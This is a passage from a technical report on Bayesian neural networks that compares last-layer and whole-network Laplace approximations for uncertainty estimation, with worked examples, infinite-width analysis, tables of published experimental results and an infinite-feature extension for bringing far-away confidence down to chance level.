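A small example shows where the missing variance matters. A classifier with two inputs and two hidden units is trained on 50 examples at (1, 0) with label 1 and 50 at (−1, 0) with label 0. One hidden unit computes $\max(0,a_1x_1+a_2x_2)$ and has the last-layer weight $w$. The other is a mirror image that handles the examples with label 0 and is inactive at the inputs considered here.

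With a prior precision of 1 on every weight, the MAP estimate has $w=a_1=1.97$ and $a_2=0$. The second input was always zero in training, so the data don't constrain $a_2$, which keeps its prior variance. The table compares a training input with one whose second coordinate is 5. The limits far from the training data come from the probit formula.

| | Input (1, 0) | Input (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | 3.89 | 3.89 |
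| Last-layer variance | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Whole-network variance | 0.90 | 98 |
| Last-layer confidence far along the ray | 99.90% | 99.90% |
| Whole-network confidence far along the ray | 99.86% | 65% |

Making every weight uncertain barely lowers the limit in the direction of the training input, because the data determine the slope of the logit in that direction. The methods disagree completely at (1, 5). The trained unit's feature doesn't depend on the second input, so it is the same at both points, and the last-layer method makes the same prediction for them. The whole-network Gaussian includes networks in which the unit responds to the second input, either positively or negatively.

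Linearisation overstates this effect somewhat. A ReLU unit can't output a negative number, so with a positive $w$ the actual logit never falls below zero here. Averaging over $a_2$ in the actual network, with the other weights fixed, gives a confidence of about 80% at (1, 5), compared with 65% in the linearised network.

### What a larger prior variance can and cannot restore

The inequality assumes that both methods use the same prior variance, but practitioners usually tune it separately for each. If the variance that the last-layer method leaves out were roughly proportional to the last-layer variance at every input, a wider last-layer prior would make the two methods almost equivalent. An experiment with tuned priors can therefore show no advantage for the whole-network method without contradicting the inequality.

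In the example, no prior variance is large enough, because with the weights held fixed, the last-layer variance at either input can't exceed 1.02 even if the prior variance is infinite.

There is also a ceiling on the training data. For an exact two-class Laplace approximation with variance $v(x_i)$ at training input $x_i$,

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,v(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\tau},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the curvature. Each term on the right is below one, so the total is less than the number of uncertain weights. One of the networks that Raha and colleagues study has 1.73 million weights, of which 65 are in the last layer. The last-layer total stays below 65 however wide the prior. With the 2,000 images they used to compute the curvature, the whole-network total could approach 2,000. The ceiling doesn't apply to unfamiliar inputs, which can activate directions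 with no curvature.

Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, give a rule for adjusting the prior when only some weights are uncertain. If $S$ of $D$ weights are uncertain, they multiply the prior precision by $S/D$. Their reasoning is that the prior variance of the linearised logit is a sum over weights,

$$\frac1\tau\sum_{d=1}^{D}g_d(x)^2,$$

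and that leaving out terms should not change its size. This is reasonable if the chosen weights have typical gradients. Last-layer weights often have much larger gradients than the average weight, so for them the rule can make the prior far too wide. For their image classifiers, Daxberger and colleagues chose the precision on validation data instead.

The choice of weights matters as well as their number. Daxberger and colleagues wanted to keep the weights with the largest posterior variance. Estimating these variances with a diagonal Laplace approximation led them to select weights whose gradients were zero on every training image, mostly because the weights' units were never active, so they switched to an estimate that ignores such weights. Raha and colleagues instead select the weights with the largest average squared gradients. They prove that if the average product of two different weights'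 gradients is the same for every pair, this is the best choice for large datasets, and choosing the weights with the smallest curvature is the worst.

Their criterion, however, favors weights that add variance on familiar inputs. A weight with zero gradient on every training input adds none there, but it keeps its full prior variance and can add variance when an unfamiliar input activates it. In the example, $a_2$ has no gradient on any training input, yet it supplies nearly all the variance at (1, 5). The weights that best reproduce uncertainty on ordinary test data may therefore not be the best for detecting unusual inputs.

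### Gaps between clusters of data

Unfamiliar inputs can also lie between groups of training examples. A model trained on patients in their twenties and seventies should be less certain about patients aged 50. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) tests several methods on this problem. Mean-field variational inference, which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, gave error bars of similar size in the gap and on the data. A linearised Laplace approximation over the network's weights gave confident predictions on the data and less certain ones in the gap. So did Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much slower method that samples from the posterior.

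The paper attributes the difference to dependencies between weights. For the network's output to vary between the clusters while still fitting both, the weights have to change together so that their effects cancel on the data. If the weights vary independently, any variation large enough to show in the gap also spoils the fit at the clusters.

A last-layer Gaussian with a full covariance includes dependencies only among the last-layer weights. It also needs suitable features. The logit's standard deviation, $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}$, is the length of $\Sigma^{1/2}\phi$. Within a linear region, $\phi$ is affine in the input, so this length is convex. Between two points in the same region, the standard deviation therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. If the gap between two clusters lies inside one linear region, the last-layer method can't be more uncertain in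 the gap than at both of its edges. The same is true of the linearised whole-network method, because its gradient is also affine within a region.

Gap uncertainty thus requires units that switch on or off inside the gap, and the last-layer method needs more of them than the whole-network method. Consider a network with one input and one hidden layer, and suppose the data determine a straight line for the logit on either side of the gap. If $K$ units switch at different points in the gap, changing the last-layer weights can only bend the logit at those points. The bends must connect the two fixed lines, which leaves at most $K-2$ degrees of freedom. When the whole network is linearised, the logit can also jump at each switching point, because the derivative of $w\max(0,ax+b)$ with respect to $b$ is $w$ when the unit is on and zero when it is off. That leaves up to $2(K-1)$ degrees of freedom.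 With two switching points, the whole-network method can therefore be uncertain in the gap while the last-layer method is certain. With ten, the whole-network method has up to 18 degrees of freedom and the last-layer method has at most 8.

In a one-input regression with two clusters of data, Daxberger and colleagues found that a last-layer Gaussian kept less of the whole network's uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than a full covariance over a well-chosen subset of the weights. They obtained the last-layer Gaussian by computing the covariance for the whole network and discarding everything outside the last-layer block. This gives the variance of $w$ when the earlier weights are free to vary, which is never smaller than the variance when they are fixed. An ordinary last-layer Laplace approximation fixes them, so at the same prior it would have shown even less uncertainty.

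Cutting out a block like this can also exaggerate uncertainty. At the training input (1, 0) in the earlier example, it would give a variance of 2.2, more than twice the whole-network value, because it keeps the variation in $w$ but drops the variation in $a_1$ that would offset it.

To test a model's uncertainty in gaps between training data, researchers often sort a dataset by one input, remove the middle third from training and test the model on that third. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* reports that the MAP estimate was competitive with Bayesian methods on three such datasets, where one would expect Bayesian methods to do better. A simple prediction can remain accurate across a gap, in which case extra uncertainty brings little benefit.

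### When training leaves too few useful features

Researchers have studied the last layer's dependence on its features mostly in neural linear models, which apply Bayesian linear regression to a network's features and so are the regression counterpart of last-layer Laplace. In *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, Ober and Rasmussen (2019) found that these models generally performed well on standard datasets and on versions with gaps, but only with careful hyperparameter tuning. In *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020) found that the usual ways of training them drastically underestimate uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs, and warned against using them unmodified in high-stakes applications.

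Ordinary training rewards features that help to predict the training labels. It doesn't reward a feature for giving the last layer another way to behave where there are no data. In the extreme case all the features are multiples of one function, $\phi(x)=h(x)\,q$ for a fixed vector $q$. The logit's mean is then proportional to $h(x)$ and its variance to $h(x)^2$, so the variance is a constant $\kappa$ times the squared mean $m^2$. The corrected logit becomes

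$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\kappa m^2}},$$

which depends on the input only through $m$ and increases with it. The correction still keeps confidence below one, but it ranks all inputs exactly as the original network did. It can't improve the AUROC, and the far-away limit is the same in every direction in which the logit grows. A network whose features are merely similar will come close to this.

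*Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Thakur and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different way to learn the features, called uncertainty-aware training. The network first learns one set of features shared by several auxiliary linear regressors, which training encourages to differ from one another. The user then discards these regressors and fits a Bayesian linear regression to the features. To serve several different regressors, the features have to support functions that agree on the data but diverge elsewhere, and the Bayesian last layer can then express that disagreement. Experts can also constrain the auxiliary regressors to encode what they know about the task.

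*BaCOUn* (2020) argues that classifiers have a related problem because their features can express boundaries between the classes but not boundaries around the data. If a network has learned only to tell cats from dogs, there may be no weighting of its features that forms a closed curve around all the cats and dogs. Far from the data, uncertainty is then high along extensions of the boundary between the two classes instead of increasing in every direction. The paper proposes training the features to distinguish training data from out-of-distribution points as well as to separate the classes.

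Both remedies change how the network learns its features, so unlike last-layer Laplace they require new training.

### The infinite-width picture

For very wide networks, it is possible to calculate how much each layer contributes. Under linearisation with prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, the prior covariance between the logits of two inputs is $\sigma_0^2\,g(x)^\top g(x')$. The inner product of the gradients is the neural tangent kernel. It is a sum over layers:

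$$g(x)^\top g(x')=\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')+\sum_{\text{earlier layers }l}g_l(x)^\top g_l(x').$$

The last-layer method keeps only the first term. The size of that term is easy to calculate for a plain ReLU network with $L$ layers of random weights and no biases, where every layer has $n$ inputs and each weight has variance $2/n$, a common choice at initialisation. The squared gradient for a layer is the squared length of its input times the squared length of the signal that backpropagation sends to its output. Each ReLU layer halves the squared length on average, and the factor of 2 in the variance restores it, so both lengths stay constant from layer to layer. In the wide limit, every layer therefore contributes equally, and the last layer supplies $1/L$ of the prior variance.

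In a ten-layer network, multiplying the last layer's prior variance by ten would thus restore the original prior variance of the logit. If each layer has 512 inputs, the factor under the $S/D$ rule would be about 4,600, because the last layer has so few of the weights. The $1/L$ share holds for random weights. Training changes the gradients, and residual connections, biases and unequal widths change the shares, so $1/L$ is only a rough guide for a trained classifier.

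Matching the prior variance leaves the covariance between different inputs unmatched. With one hidden layer and two inputs of equal length at an angle $\alpha$, the last layer's term, relative to its value at $\alpha=0$, is

$$\frac{\sin\alpha+(\pi-\alpha)\cos\alpha}{\pi},$$

and the first layer's is $\cos\alpha\,(1-\alpha/\pi)$. The table shows how much of the prior variance remains at one input after the model has observed the exact logit at the other. Rescaling the prior has no effect on these percentages.

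| Angle between the inputs | Last layer only | Both layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| 30° | 22% | 36% |
| 90° | 90% | 97% |

The relative difference between the two methods is largest close to the observed input. At small angles from that input, the remaining variance grows with the square of the angle when only the last layer is uncertain, but in proportion to the angle when both layers are. The whole-network method becomes uncertain sooner as an input moves away from the data because the earlier layers' terms contain the jumps that also create extra uncertainty in gaps.

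A Gaussian over the last layer can still express gap uncertainty if the fixed features are numerous and varied enough, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that they are. As the width of a network with random weights goes to infinity, its prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process. The covariance of this process is the last-layer term alone, because an infinitely wide layer of random features already includes every feature that another random draw could provide. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) tested exact inference with this process on two clusters of data in five dimensions and found increased uncertainty between them. Mean-field variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout, applied to finite networks, lost much of this increase and were often more confident between the clusters than on them.

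## Comparing last-layer and whole-network posteriors in experiments

In most published comparisons, a Gaussian over all of a network's weights does little or no better than one over only the last layer's weights, although it takes far longer to compute. Ensembles of separately trained networks often do better than either. Many of these comparisons disadvantage the whole-network methods by using coarse approximations or few samples for them. But a 2026 comparison that treats whole-network and last-layer methods alike also finds that they perform about equally well.

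### Image classifiers with ten and a hundred classes

Kristiadi and colleagues compared last-layer Laplace with two whole-network versions. The diagonal version treats all weights as independent. The Kronecker version keeps the dependencies within each layer but ignores those between layers. The researchers trained a small convolutional network, LeNet, on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on the other datasets, and averaged the results over ten trials. To create inputs far from the training data, they multiplied the pixel values of 2,000 uniform noise images by 2,000.

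The table gives mean confidence followed by AUROC, both in percent. The rows for familiar test images have no AUROC.

| Training set and test images | MAP | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: familiar | 99.2 | 98.4 | 84.5 | 92.9 |
| MNIST: letters | 82.3 / 89.2 | 70.2 / 92.0 | 54.5 / 87.7 | 58.7 / 89.6 |
| MNIST: clothing | 66.3 / 97.4 | 56.0 / 98.2 | 42.5 / 96.3 | 39.9 / 98.6 |
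| MNIST: scaled noise | 100.0 / 0.1 | 99.9 / 9.6 | 84.9 / 53.7 | 55.6 / 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10: familiar | 97.1 | 92.8 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-10: house numbers | 62.5 / 95.8 | 45.9 / 96.4 | 43.3 / 95.5 | 43.0 / 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10: scenes | 74.5 / 91.9 | 57.4 / 92.7 | 49.0 / 92.8 | 47.6 / 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10: scaled noise | 98.7 / 10.9 | 17.4 / 100.0 | 60.7 / 89.6 | 61.8 / 87.6 |
| SVHN: familiar | 98.5 | 93.2 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
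| SVHN: CIFAR-10 | 70.4 / 95.4 | 43.4 / 97.2 | 38.0 / 97.6 | 41.2 / 97.5 |
| SVHN: scenes | 71.7 / 95.5 | 44.3 / 97.3 | 39.5 / 97.5 | 42.0 / 97.5 |
| SVHN: scaled noise | 98.7 / 11.9 | 27.5 / 99.6 | 60.8 / 92.8 | 62.4 / 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100: familiar | 81.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100: house numbers | 53.5 / 78.8 | 42.7 / 80.4 | 46.0 / 79.6 | 41.4 / 80.1 |
| CIFAR-100: scenes | 50.7 / 81.0 | 39.8 / 82.6 | 43.5 / 81.5 | 39.7 / 81.6 |
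| CIFAR-100: scaled noise | 99.5 / 2.8 | 5.9 / 99.9 | 41.5 / 84.2 | 37.1 / 84.2 |

On scaled noise, the last-layer method clearly beat both whole-network methods on three of the four datasets. On MNIST, it ranked about nine in ten pairs of one noise image and one digit in the wrong order, while the Kronecker version ranked nearly all of them correctly.

The methods had similar AUROCs on unfamiliar images of ordinary size. Averaged over the eight pairs of datasets, AUROC was 90.6% for the MAP estimate, 92.1% for the last-layer method, 91.1% for the diagonal whole-network method and 91.5% for the Kronecker whole-network method. The whole-network methods often gave these images lower confidence than the last-layer method did, but on most datasets they also lowered confidence on familiar images.

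### The failure on MNIST

Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the architecture and training procedure may have made the eigenvalues of the posterior covariance too small. We can estimate how small from the reported confidence. At this distance, nearly every sampled network assigns almost all its probability to one class, so a mean confidence of 99.9% implies that only about one sample in a thousand predicted a different class from the majority. In a two-class problem, the mean slope would then be about three standard deviations from zero.

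Splitting the prior between two Kronecker factors makes the Gaussian too narrow, which may have contributed to the problem. The two-class version, which used the exact Hessian and the closed formula, did not have this problem on MNIST.

In another experiment, Kristiadi and colleagues reduced overconfidence without modelling uncertainty about the earlier layers. They trained networks of the same design with a Gaussian process in place of the last layer. On scaled MNIST noise, this model had a mean confidence of 58.6% and an AUROC of 99.7%. However, it has to be trained from the start, and when trained on CIFAR-100 it was much worse than last-layer Laplace at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 63.1% on house numbers.

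### Running times

The last-layer method's advantage in speed is much larger than any difference in accuracy. The table gives the times, in seconds, that Kristiadi and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The prediction times are for the whole test set.

| Method | Fitting | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | – | 1.2 |
| Last layer | 23.0 | 1.7 |
| All layers, diagonal | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| All layers, Kronecker | 78.1 | 151.0 |

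Fitting the diagonal version takes no longer than fitting the last-layer version, because both need one pass over the training data. Prediction with the diagonal version is slow because each of the 20 sampled networks has to process every image, whereas the last-layer method computes each image's features once and samples only the logits. This also slows tuning, since each candidate prior variance needs a new set of predictions on validation data.

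### What the comparison did not hold equal

At the same prior variance, an exact whole-network Gaussian gives every input at least as much variance as a last-layer Gaussian. So the whole-network methods' far higher confidence on CIFAR-10 noise must come from other differences between the methods.

The last-layer experiments used 100 samples, while the whole-network experiments used 20. Suppose every sampled network is certain of its answer and all ten classes are equally likely to win. The reported confidence is then the share of samples that chose the most popular class. By chance, this share averages about 15% with 100 samples and 21% with 20. The last-layer result of 17.4% is therefore close to the lowest average that 100 such samples can give, and no posterior would be likely to reach it with 20. But the whole-network results were above 60%, so the number of samples explains only a small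 part of the gap.

A more important difference is that Kristiadi and colleagues made whole-network predictions by sampling weights for all layers and running the resulting networks, without linearising them. Daxberger and colleagues warn that this can work poorly when the covariance comes from the Gauss-Newton matrix, because that matrix describes the curvature of the linearised network while the predictions come from the original one. Small random changes in many layers can combine so that the sampled networks no longer fit the training data. Tuning then leads to a narrower prior, which also reduces uncertainty far from the data.

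Edeling and Coveney (2026) show this effect on a small regression problem in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*. They fitted a network with 2,701 weights to a noisy sum of two sine waves and made its weights uncertain only in the directions with the largest curvature. With 1,000 training points, they needed 43 directions for the 90% intervals to cover 90% of held-out data. Sampled networks then gave a poor mean prediction and poor intervals.

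Linearisation kept the mean at the trained network's prediction and made the intervals much narrower. But even with 50 directions, nominal 95% intervals covered only about 40% of the held-out data. The choice of directions probably explains much of this low coverage, since the variance is smallest where the curvature is largest, and linearisation can't restore variance that another approximation has removed.

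Edeling and Coveney's remedy is to divide the log likelihood by the number of training examples, which widens the Gaussian. With this change, two directions were enough. The division deliberately introduces the same scaling error as using an averaged Hessian. It can produce useful intervals, but the resulting Gaussian no longer approximates the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

### Separately tuned priors

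Kristiadi and colleagues also tuned each method's prior variance separately, using the objective that rewards uncertainty on noise. Even equal prior variances would not have made the methods comparable, because the printed formulas use the prior differently. In a direction without curvature, the last-layer formula gives the prior precision $\tau$, while the Kronecker formula for all layers gives $\tau^2$.

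Calibration on ordinary test images depends a good deal on training and tuning. The table lists calibration errors in percent, adding the whole-network methods to the results reported earlier for ordinary and ACET networks.

| Dataset and training | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3.6 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ACET | 12.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
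| SVHN, ordinary | 5.2 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| SVHN, ACET | 9.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The last-layer method was best calibrated on ordinary networks and worst on ACET networks. Since the order reversed when the training changed, neither kind of posterior seems to describe uncertainty better in general.

### A comparison with both methods linearised

Wilson and colleagues avoid several of these problems by applying the same procedure to the last layer and to the whole network. They linearise the trained classifier, draw random starting weights around the trained ones, and run gradient descent until the linearised network reproduces the trained network's logits on the training data. Repeating this gives a set of networks that agree on the training data but can differ elsewhere. The last-layer version varies only the last layer's weights. Neither version needs a diagonal or Kronecker approximation.

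The last-layer posterior had the better log-likelihood on seven of nine regression datasets, though on most of them the difference was within the variation between runs. The clearest difference was on a dataset of songs, where the negative log-likelihood was 0.40 for the last layer and 0.65 for the whole network.

Wilson and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used the variance of the predicted probabilities to separate correct predictions from errors and from unfamiliar images. Neither the last-layer nor the whole-network version consistently did better. Deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, were the strongest method on the first three datasets, but the researchers didn't have the resources to run them on ImageNet.

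In a language experiment, Wilson and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million weights) to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions was 0.842 for the whole-network version and 0.823 for the last-layer version. The whole-network version took 2.55 hours and used 71 gigabytes of memory, while the last-layer version took 0.26 hours and used 21 gigabytes. They report no statistical difference in AUROC, but they had only five runs. If the runs were independent, the results would also be compatible with a whole-network advantage of 0.04.

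The sampling procedure has a weakness that particularly affects the last layer, where the uncertainty depends on when training stops and on numerical precision. A classifier usually has far more training examples than last-layer features. If the features are linearly independent across the training set, only one setting of the last-layer weights reproduces the trained logits, and gradient descent run to convergence would bring every sample back to it. The samples differ because some combinations of features barely vary in the training data, and gradient descent makes almost no progress along them before it stops. The samples therefore don't come from the Laplace approximation described in this report. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge the incomplete convergence and suggest that it may help.

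The theoretical argument, which compares the marginal likelihoods of the two linearised models, is weaker than the experiments. For networks with random weights, the whole-network model has the higher marginal likelihood when there are many more training examples than features, as with a ResNet-50 (2,048 features) on ImageNet (1.28 million images). After training, the last-layer model had the higher marginal likelihood.

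This reversal is nearly automatic. After training, Wilson and colleagues centre both models on the trained network, which already fits the labels, so the measure mainly penalises prior variance. At the same prior precision, the whole-network model always has at least as much prior variance, because the earlier layers add to it. A model with no uncertainty would score even better, so the result doesn't show that the last layer's uncertainty is more accurate.

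In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, small, linearised changes to the features of one trained network added little on these tasks. Deep ensembles, in which each network learns different features, did best. These results don't establish their broader conclusion that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves.

### Tasks where the choice of weights matters

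Raha and colleagues measured how closely a Gaussian over some of a network's weights reproduces the predictive standard deviation of the whole-network Laplace approximation. They used a regression network with 98,801 weights that predicts a song's release year, and a ResNet-110 for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. In both cases, a subset of the weights with the largest average squared gradients reproduced the standard deviation at least as closely as a last layer of similar size, and larger subsets reproduced it more closely.

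The larger subsets didn't necessarily give better predictions, since the target was itself an approximation. The methods differed only in which weights they covered. A last-layer Gaussian with its own prior might have come closer to the target, at least in the average amount of uncertainty.

A second experiment tested decision-making with the wheel bandit, in which an agent sees a random point on a disk and chooses one of five actions. Only the right action earns a large reward, and only near the edge, on 9.75% of the disk. The agent samples a reward for each action from its predictive distribution and takes the action with the highest sample, so it needs useful uncertainty estimates to discover where the large rewards are. Raha and colleagues ran 16,000 rounds with 25 random seeds and measured regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. With 500 well-chosen weights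 out of 11,001, regret was much lower than with the existing methods, which included a Gaussian over the last layer. An agent that used only the MAP estimate did poorly.

Exploration may need a posterior over more than the last layer because the agent's early data cover few of the situations it will meet, so the features it has learned may not distinguish the rewarding ones. A classifier trained on 50,000 varied images is more likely to have learned useful features. This would explain why Raha and colleagues found a clear advantage and Wilson and colleagues did not, though no experiment has compared the two settings directly.

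### Fine-tuned language models and robots

For large models, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) allows a compromise between last-layer and whole-network posteriors. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to the weights of some layers, so fine-tuning trains only a small number of new weights. A Laplace approximation over these new weights includes uncertainty about the earlier layers, but only in the directions the adapters allow. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes the usual version, which approximates the curvature with Kronecker factors and linearises the model to obtain Gaussian logits.

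A Laplace approximation over LoRA weights takes considerably more computation than a last-layer Gaussian. According to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), even the Kronecker factors need so much memory that the method has to compress them further, and each prediction requires backpropagation through the model. The method also brings no large gain in accuracy over ordinary LoRA and involves a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, according to *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025).

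Much of the benefit may also depend on the prior. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* compares adapters trained with and without a prior whose precision it estimates before fine-tuning. Training with the prior improved the calibration of the MAP estimate itself. The precision chosen after training mattered much less in that case, and all the methods for choosing it reached similar likelihoods. When adapters were trained without a prior, maximising the marginal likelihood selected precisions orders of magnitude lower. A comparison of Laplace methods on such adapters can therefore end up measuring how well each method compensates for an overconfident MAP estimate.

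Using only the last layer isn't always faster. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) fitted a diagonal Gaussian to the final layer of SmolVLA, a robot-control model with 550 million weights. This took about five hours per trained model on a consumer graphics card, longer than training a second model for an ensemble. The two-member ensemble's uncertainty was also much more closely related to the robot's success rate. However, the Gaussian was diagonal, an approximation that Daxberger and colleagues advise against, and each estimate relied on a single sampled model, so the result counts against this simplified version more than against last-layer methods in general.

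### Whether a more exact posterior helps

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo doesn't assume that the posterior is Gaussian. Gillis and Trappenberg call the version that uses the whole training set at every step a gold-standard reference, and report that approximations that need less computation often differ from it substantially. But a more accurate posterior doesn't necessarily give better uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data.

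Daxberger and colleagues compared last-layer Laplace with a faster form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that estimates gradients from small batches and can sample from several peaks of the posterior. They also tested deep ensembles, mean-field variational inference and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through during training. The table gives average results, in percent, on unfamiliar images.

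| Method | MNIST: confidence | MNIST: AUROC | CIFAR-10: confidence | CIFAR-10: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 65.7 | 97.5 | 65.4 | 94.0 |
| Variational inference | 73.2 | 95.8 | 58.8 | 88.7 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 69.2 | 96.1 | 69.4 | 90.6 |
| SWAG | 75.8 | 96.5 | 68.1 | 91.3 |
| Last-layer Laplace, default | 67.5 | 96.2 | 69.0 | 92.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace, empirical Fisher | 56.1 | 96.4 | 55.7 | 92.4 |

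Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was no better than last-layer Laplace on MNIST and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. It also lost some accuracy on in-distribution CIFAR-10 images, whereas last-layer Laplace kept the original network's accuracy. On rotated digits and corrupted photographs, all the Bayesian methods improved considerably on the MAP estimate, and last-layer Laplace with the empirical Fisher gave the best results on the corrupted data. This form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is inexact because it uses small batches, so the experiment doesn't settle how the true posterior would perform.

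The true posterior may not do better, because some of a Laplace approximation's low confidence far from the data comes from its errors. In the worked example with two perfectly separated classes and a weak prior, the Gaussian gave a confidence of 64% far from the data, while the exact posterior gave almost 100%.

Exact inference can also add unnecessary uncertainty. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every training image. Weight decay drives the weights attached to that pixel to zero, so the MAP network's output doesn't depend on it. In the exact posterior, these weights keep their prior variance because the training data don't constrain them. If a camera fault brightens the corner, the sampled networks' predictions vary at random, although the correct label hasn't changed. A last-layer method keeps the first layer at the MAP estimate and is unaffected. The same extra uncertainty could be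 useful on an image of something new. Which effect matters more depends on the kind of shift, which can't be determined from the training data.

### What a single network misses

In Daxberger and colleagues' comparison, deep ensembles had the highest AUROC on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the ensembles ranked 6.0% of image pairs in the wrong order, compared with 7.8% for default last-layer Laplace. They took two to five times as long as a single network, while the last-layer method added almost no time.

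Daxberger and colleagues point out that practitioners can combine the two approaches after training by fitting a last-layer Gaussian to each member of an ensemble. The two sources of uncertainty may complement each other, because separately trained networks can learn different features and each Gaussian covers different ways of using one network's features.

Figures from different studies can be compared meaningfully only if the methods use the same test images and networks trained in the same way. Kristiadi and colleagues reported an AUROC of 96.4% for last-layer Laplace on a single CIFAR-10 network, higher than the 94.0% that Daxberger and colleagues reported for deep ensembles, but the first figure is for house numbers alone and the second is an average over several sets of unfamiliar images.

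Ensembles also have less of an advantage in some realistic settings. Daxberger and colleagues tested five tasks from WILDS, a benchmark in which the test data come from new hospitals, regions, countries or users. Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the MAP estimate and competitive with both temperature scaling and ensembles, especially on the shifted data. They built the ensembles from models that other researchers had trained in different ways, so ensembles designed for the purpose might have done better.

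### When to pay for more than the last layer

For a classifier trained on plenty of varied data, the evidence favours starting with a last-layer posterior, using a full covariance where memory allows. If the results are poor, it makes sense to check the prior variance and the approximation first, because a diagonal covariance, split Kronecker factors or too few samples can all cause failures unrelated to the earlier layers.

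If a network is overconfident on a particular kind of unfamiliar input, a practitioner can compare the linearised whole-network variance on a few hundred such inputs with the variance on a few hundred familiar ones. This requires only gradients and an approximate covariance. If the whole-network variance separates the two groups and the last-layer variance doesn't, the whole-network posterior is probably worth the additional computation. If neither variance separates them, a wider Gaussian around the same network is unlikely to help.

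Whole-network or carefully chosen partial posteriors are most promising for small networks that guide exploration, as in the wheel bandit, and for models that nobody has the resources to retrain. Where retraining is possible, an ensemble is usually a better use of computation than one network with a sampled whole-network posterior. At the speeds Kristiadi and colleagues measured, five networks, each with a last-layer Gaussian, would classify the CIFAR-10 test set in about 8.5 seconds, compared with 100 to 151 seconds for the sampled posteriors. Most of the ensemble's added computation would go into training the other four networks.

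## Bringing far-away confidence down to chance level

If a last-layer Laplace approximation still leaves confidence too high far from the data, adding variance that grows faster than the square of the distance can bring it down to chance level. The infinite-feature extension by Kristiadi and colleagues does this without retraining the network. Other methods model where the training data lie or build distance into the last layer, and most require new training. All these methods rely on a rule that somebody chose, because the training data don't show how uncertain a model should be about distant inputs.

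### Why infinitely many features change the limit

With a last-layer Gaussian, confidence can stay above chance level in the far-away limit because the network has finitely many ReLU features. Beyond some distance no further features switch on, so the variance can grow only quadratically, which is too slow to outweigh the growing mean.

Suppose instead that a model with one input $x$ has $n$ features $\max(0,x-c_i)$, which switch on at regular intervals between 0 and a distant point $c_{\max}$. Each feature has an independent Gaussian weight with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2c_{\max}/n$. At a positive $x$, every feature with $c_i<x$ is active and contributes $(x-c_i)^2$ times the variance of its weight. As $n$ grows, the sum becomes an integral:

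$$\sigma^2\int_0^x(x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{\sigma^2x^3}{3}.$$

The variance is now cubic because the number of active features also increases with distance. The same calculation for two positive inputs gives their covariance, the cubic spline kernel:

$$k(x,x')=\sigma^2\left(\frac{\bar x^3}{3}-\frac{\bar x^2(x+x')}{2}+\bar x\,x\,x'\right),\qquad \bar x=\min(x,x').$$

This kernel is zero for negative inputs, so the extension adds a mirror image built from features that switch on to the left. Under the double-sided kernel, the variance at $x$ is $\sigma^2|x|^3/3$. For an input with $N$ coordinates, the kernel is the average over coordinates, which gives a variance of

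$$k(x,x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^N|x_i|^3.$$

A product would be zero whenever a single coordinate was zero, whereas the average adds variance as soon as any coordinate is large.

### Adding the kernel to a trained network

The extension adds an independent random function with mean zero and this kernel to each logit of the trained network. If the training inputs lie close to the origin, the random function is almost zero there, and the training labels provide almost no information about it. Its posterior is therefore nearly the same as its prior, so the prior can be used without fitting. Each logit keeps its mean, and its variance rises from $v$ to $v+k(x,x)$.

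Kristiadi and colleagues state that the kernel is at most of order $r^3$ for inputs whose squared length is at most $r$, where $r<1$. Their proof works only if the length itself is at most $r$. Under their stated condition, the kernel is of order $r^{3/2}$, which is still small if $r$ is small enough. In practice, centring and scaling the data can always make the kernel small. For example, dividing every input by 10 has the same effect on the kernel as dividing $\sigma^2$ by 1,000.

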